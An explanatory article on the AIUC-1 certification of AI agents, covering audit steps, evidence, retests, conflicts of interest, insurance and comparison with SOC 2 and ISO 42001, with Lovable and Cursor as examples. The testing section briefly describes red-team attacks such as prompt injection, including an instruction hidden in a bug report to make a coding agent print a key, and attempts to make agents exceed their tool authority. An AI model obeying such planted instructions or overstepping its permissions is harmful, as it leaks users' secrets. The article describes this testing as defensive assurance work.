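An AIUC-1 certificate applies to a particular AI agent for 12 months. To get one, a vendor gives an audit firm evidence that it meets the standard and lets AIUC attack the agent in tests. Critics treat this work as useful evidence, but they object to how much the vendor decides for itself and how many roles AIUC has in the process.

### From scoping to the certificate

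The vendor first agrees with the auditor on what to assess. According to *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, a page by the audit firm Sensiba, this step involves identifying the agent, reviewing its architecture and establishing what evidence the vendor must supply. The maker of a coding agent has to decide, for example, whether the scope includes the deployment tool and the MCP servers that customers can connect. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) explains that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. The certificate then covers only that agent.

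The next step is to look for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards. Schellman says AIUC's own staff do this and then help the vendor fill the gaps. Sensiba says its auditors do much of this work, so the division of labor may vary. When Sensiba received provisional accreditation, it explained that the auditor must also review production code, configuration and logs. These are much better evidence than a vendor's answers to a questionnaire, because a log can show whether a safeguard ran.

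AIUC then tests the agent by attacking the production system, Limebear writes in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the certified voice-AI company ElevenLabs. The tests check for prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and invented answers. For a coding agent, a tester might hide an instruction in a bug report and see whether the agent prints a key. A vendor can fix any failures and try again, as Cursor may have done between its two rounds of testing. The certificate describes the repaired product, so a buyer has to read the report to find out what failed initially.

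The number of tests varies widely. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 in 14 risk categories, while KPMG (2026), the accounting firm, reports more than 900 for its own certified platform. As a statistical rule of thumb, if an agent passes all of n independent tests, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Spread evenly over 14 categories, 5,835 tests come to about 417 per category, which gives a limit of 0.7%. The same split of 900 tests gives about 64 per category and a limit of 4.7%. The true limits are probably higher because, according to Mindgard, many of the scenarios are variants of the same attack. A real attacker may also try attacks that AIUC did not test.

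Finally, the auditor writes a report and sends it to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue it, but Sensiba and Schellman (2026) both say AIUC does. The whole process usually takes four to eight weeks, or up to ten according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

### What counts as evidence

A published policy may be enough evidence for a rule about what the vendor promises, but a rule about what the agent does requires configuration, logs or tests. The table applies this distinction to some requirements that matter for coding agents. The rows for D003 and D004 follow AIUC's refund example, and the others are illustrations.

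| Requirement | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A004, guidance on confidential information | Terms of use, instructions to users | Whether users follow them |
| A008, secrets | Filter code and settings, a test with planted keys | Kinds of key that the test left out |
| B006, unauthorised actions | Network limits, records of alerts | Whether customers can turn the limits off |
| B010, generated code | Agent instructions, templates, scanner settings, test results | Flaws that no test covered |
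| D003, tool calls | Tool permissions, transaction limits, records of calls | Calls outside the period the auditor sampled |
| D004, tests of tool calls | AIUC's attempts to make the agent exceed its authority | Attacks that AIUC did not try |
| E001, plan for security breaches | The written plan, records of a drill | Whether the plan works under pressure |

A certificate provides the weakest evidence where a vendor can satisfy a requirement with paperwork. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to check the testing behind principles C (safety) and F (society), because documents alone can satisfy some of their controls. Principle F includes cyber misuse, which for a coding agent means requests to write malware, and a policy against such requests doesn't show how the agent responds to them.

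A company that passes receives a full audit report, the certificate and a badge for its marketing, according to Limebear. Most people will see only the badge. Limebear counts 130 controls in the standard, half of them optional, so two vendors with the same badge could in principle differ on 65 of them. A buyer needs the report to find out, for example, whether a vendor chose the optional sandbox.

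### Retests, renewal and changes to the agent

AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months, and the auditor reviews everything again after a year. For a certificate dated 22 July 2026, retests are due by late October, January and April, and renewal is due in July 2027. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser recommends asking for evidence from the latest retest.

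Mindgard notes that AIUC has published no procedure for a failed retest, so a buyer can't tell whether AIUC would suspend the certificate at once or give the vendor time to fix the problem, or whether customers would hear about it. A contract that requires certification should cover this case, for instance by making the vendor report a failed retest within a few days.

AIUC gives its most detailed advice on scope and reassessment in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, alongside the July 2026 text of the standard. The advice is for financial institutions, so it does not bind AIUC's own certificates. AIUC advises them to record the whole configuration they assessed, including model versions, system prompts, tools, credentials, memory, approval points and the production environment. It writes that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether the finished system has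 appropriate controls.

The institution should reassess the system after any material change. AIUC's examples include a new model or model version, a rewritten system prompt, an added tool, wider permissions, a different customer population and a serious incident. AIUC also suggests recording a status, such as approved, restricted or suspended. If AIUC published such a status for each of its own certificates, buyers would know what happened after a failed retest.

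Coding agents change in these ways all the time. Suppose AIUC finishes its tests on 22 July, the vendor switches to a new model on 1 August and the next tests take place on 22 October. Customers then use an untested combination of agent and model for 82 days under a valid certificate. AIUC prefers to reassess only the affected part, but this saves less work than usual because the model influences almost everything the agent does. The vendor's policies would still be valid, but AIUC would have to repeat the tests on generated code, secrets and prompt injection. If customers can choose among several models, as in Cursor, they also need to know which ones AIUC tested.

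### The certificates of Lovable and Cursor

Lovable (2026) announced on 22 July that it was the first coding-agent platform to earn the certificate. AIUC had published its requirements on secrets and generated code only a week earlier, and Lovable doesn't say which revision the auditor used. Its post mentions 51 requirements, which matches the July text but is weak evidence that the auditor used it, because Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) gave the same number in March, when only 49 were active.

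Lovable's own description of the standard is better evidence, because it lists secrets management and secure defaults for generated code among the subjects covered. Neither had its own requirement before July, so the assessment probably followed the July text. However, a process of four to eight weeks would have begun between 27 May and 24 June, when that text was still a draft. Lovable had worked with AIUC on the risks of coding agents that spring and may well have known the draft. The audit report should show which text was used, and a buyer who cares about A008 or B010 should check it.

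It is also easy to read too much into Lovable's claims. Gustafsson (2026), in *Lovable is now the first AI coding platform certified to AIUC-1*, writes that certification meant "going through 75 agent risks and 51 requirements". The 75 risks come from the non-binding list in the joint white paper, and going through 51 requirements doesn't mean meeting them all, because some are optional. Gustafsson also names sandboxed execution as a subject of the standard, but doesn't state whether Lovable chose that optional control. The white paper may answer this, since the post says it explains how Lovable meets each requirement.

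Cursor's certificate is harder to date. ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026), a record from a service that tracks changes to company policies, shows AIUC-1 on Cursor's security page on 27 August. The version captured on 16 July listed only a SOC 2 report. The record doesn't include the revision of AIUC-1. Moras' announcement for Cursor lists secrets protection and secure code generation among the areas covered, which again suggests the July text of AIUC-1. Cursor provides its certificates and reports on request, so a customer can check the revision and scope.

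Later certificates went to other kinds of product. KPMG announced one on 27 August for a platform that collects knowledge within organisations. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports another in November for a maker of financial software. Lovable and Cursor appear to be the only vendors with a certified coding agent so far.

### Who sets the scope and picks the auditor

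Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. AIUC has since proposed a definition broadly in line with NIST's to the Financial Stability Board. Adding that definition to the standard would make the term clearer, but a vendor could still submit only its safest product.

Buyers of a platform like Lovable most need to distinguish the agent from the applications it builds. Limebear writes that companies building voice agents on ElevenLabs' certified platform start with up to 75% of the requirements met, but they still have to complete their own certification. Lovable's certificate presumably doesn't cover its customers' applications either. A customer's settings can also differ from those AIUC tested. Cursor passed in an enterprise configuration with its safeguards on,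 so the result is poor evidence of how secure it is in Run Everything mode.

Zeltser's second objection is that the vendor chooses its auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and he writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2. AIUC-1 vendors can choose from a growing number of auditors. Sensiba names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other auditors, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of operational controls. Competition may lower prices, but it also lets a vendor look for the least demanding auditor.

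AIUC limits this problem by running the technical tests itself and by accrediting the auditors. The auditor Sensiba received full accreditation in November after a "witness audit", in which AIUC observed its assessment of Cresta, a customer-service AI platform (Sensiba, 2026). A company with a lenient auditor would still have to pass AIUC's tests, although these can't detect a missing policy or a log that nobody reads.

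National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States, check the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, while AIUC itself checks the auditors for its own standard, AIUC-1. An anonymous wiki page describes Schellman as an ANAB-accredited auditor for AIUC-1, but in its announcement Schellman claims ANAB accreditation only for ISO 42001.

### One company in four roles

Zeltser's third objection, which he considers the most consequential, is that AIUC has conflicts of interest at every step because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He credits this argument to Zack Korman, a security researcher. According to Mindgard, the argument applies whatever the exact structure of AIUC's insurance business.

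AIUC could face conflicts of interest. If it makes the standard stricter, fewer vendors will apply, and if it makes the tests harsher, paying customers will have to wait longer. It may also lose an insurance customer each time it refuses a certificate. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor and gives no advice, but AIUC says its own staff help vendors close gaps and then test the result. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the rules for bodies that certify management systems, forbids them from offering consultancy on such systems.

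AIUC also has business ties with companies it certifies. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to audit firms, announced in May that its agents had earned the certificate. In the same announcement, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that Fieldguide's platform supports AIUC-1 audits. AIUC gains if auditors adopt the platform, so a separate certifier would have made the result more convincing, although nothing suggests that AIUC treated Fieldguide leniently.

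Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, a model that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reject the comparison, arguing that AIUC, unlike a rating agency, loses money when the agents it has certified fail. However, TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive Rune Kvist, describes the standard as modelled on SOC 2 and Moody's ratings. The founders present the combination of standards, audits and insurance as an advantage, and in Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence* they explain how it is meant to give companies confidence in AI.

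Whether this is true depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. AIUC designs the policy, sets the price and signs up customers, while a licensed partner pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one partner. The Next Web's *Lovable's answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd's* reports that the cover comes from Lloyd's of London, a market where insurers share risks. This is consistent with Mindgard's account. AIUC earns a commission, part of which may depend on how few claims there are.

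A hypothetical example shows how this affects the incentive. Suppose customers pay $100 in premiums, and AIUC gets a fixed $20 plus 10% of any profit the insurer makes. If claims come to $40, the insurer makes a $40 profit after paying the fixed $20. It gives AIUC $4 of that profit, so AIUC earns $24 and the insurer keeps $36. If claims rise to $90, AIUC still earns $20, while the insurer loses $10. The extra claims cost AIUC $4 and the insurer $46. AIUC's income from certification is the same in both cases.

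The harm to AIUC would grow over time, because an insurer that kept losing money would raise its prices or end the partnership, and buyers would lose trust in the certificate. The founders have a point, but if Mindgard's account is right, this incentive is weaker and takes effect more slowly than one created by a direct loss. There is also no such incentive for certified agents that nobody has insured.

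### What the insurance covers

The first policy started in February 2026. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that provides incorrect information to a customer. TBPN Digest says the policy covers data leakage and financial loss from hallucinations. Neither source gives the policy's limits or exclusions.

Those terms matter even more for coding agents, whose mistakes may surface late. If an agent writes a vulnerable login page and an intruder finds it two years later, the payout may depend on whether the policy is still in force when the claim arrives. The Next Web says customers who use a certified agent are insured, but neither of Lovable's posts about its certificate mentions insurance. A customer should ask to see the policy before relying on it.

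The Next Web argues that insurance holds companies to account better than a voluntary code of conduct, because an insurer must be willing to lose money if the controls fail. Insurance also makes someone contractually responsible for the cost while the law on AI agents remains unclear. Kvist made a related argument to Fortune in 2025, saying that agents create greater liability because they come with a promise to do the customer's work. Insurance can be useful for these reasons even if it proves little about safety. An insurer can profit from covering agents with weak safeguards if it charges enough or excludes the worst losses. A payout to the company also doesn't recover the personal data of its application's users.

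No claims figures appear to be public, and the policies are so new that there may be few claims to count. AIUC says its tests generate the "empirical risk profile" that insurers need, but the tests supply only part of it:

expected yearly loss = risky situations per year × chance of failure in each × average cost of a failure

Tests can estimate the chance of failure, but insurers need experience from real use to estimate how often risky situations occur and how much a failure costs.

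### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 attest

SOC 2 is a report in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls. The criteria come from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US professional body for accountants. In a Type II report, the auditor examines whether the controls worked over six to twelve months, according to a comparison of the schemes by Fini, an AI vendor.

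ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An accredited body first reviews the management system's documents and design, then evaluates how it works in practice, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A company's controls | A company's management of AI | A particular agent |
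| Result | Auditor's report | Certificate for three years, with annual checks | Certificate for one year, with quarterly tests |
| Supervision of auditors | Professional rules and peer review | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Attacks on the agent | Not required | Not required | Required |

Of SOC 2, ISO 42001 and AIUC-1, only AIUC-1 has a control (A008.2) on secrets, such as API keys, in the code an agent writes. A SOC 2 report may show that the vendor protects its own keys, and an ISO 42001 certificate shows that the vendor has a process for managing AI risks.

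SOC 2 covers a longer period. Several months of records can show that staff stopped reviewing access halfway through, which an eight-week assessment could miss. AIUC's quarterly tests check how the agent behaves, but they wouldn't show this either, so a careful buyer would ask for more than one of these documents. Zeltser recommends checking for ISO 42001 alongside AIUC-1, and Cursor lists both on its security page, together with SOC 2 Type II.

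### The joint offering with the AICPA

The AICPA and AIUC announced a joint assurance offering in October 2026. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The two organizations claim it is the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

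The offering could help most with doubts about the auditors. Firms that issue SOC 2 reports must follow professional rules on independence, and other accountants review their work. If those rules also apply to the AIUC-1 part, AIUC will no longer be the only body supervising its auditors. But the vendor still chooses and pays the auditor in a SOC 2 engagement. Peer review hasn't removed every concern about SOC 2 reports either, since the AICPA's Peer Review Board has issued guidance on identifying risks in these engagements, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

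It might also make the scope clearer. A SOC 2 report contains the vendor's description of the system the auditor examined, so a buyer could compare it with the product on sale. The vendor would still decide what the audit covers.

The offering doesn't appear to separate AIUC's roles. In November, Sensiba still described AIUC as both the accrediting body and the company that runs the technical tests. Zeltser's third objection and Korman's argument therefore still apply. They would be much weaker if an unrelated organisation ran the tests or decided who receives a certificate.

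SOC 2 may soon cover some of the same subjects. KPMG expects forthcoming changes to the SOC 2 criteria to address emerging technologies such as AI. The new criteria won't replace AIUC's tests unless they also require test attacks on the agent.

### Whether certification reduces incidents

No published study seems to link AIUC-1 certification to fewer incidents. Simply comparing certified and uncertified vendors would be misleading, because companies that seek a certificate probably already spend more on security. There are also too few certified vendors for such a comparison. If 10% of uncertified vendors had a serious incident in a given year and certification halved that rate, a researcher would need about 430 vendors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

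AIUC could provide useful evidence much sooner. It should already have test results for many agents from before and after repairs, and from the quarterly retests. If it published the pass rates without naming vendors, outsiders could see whether the process makes agents harder to attack, at least in AIUC's own tests.

Evidence about real incidents would require vendors to report them in a common form. AIUC has proposed one to the Financial Stability Board. The proposed form classifies incidents and near misses by the source of the failure, the consequence, the time to detection and the control that limited the loss. If AIUC made such reports a condition of certification, researchers could begin to check whether, for example, agents with the optional sandbox cause less damage than agents without it.
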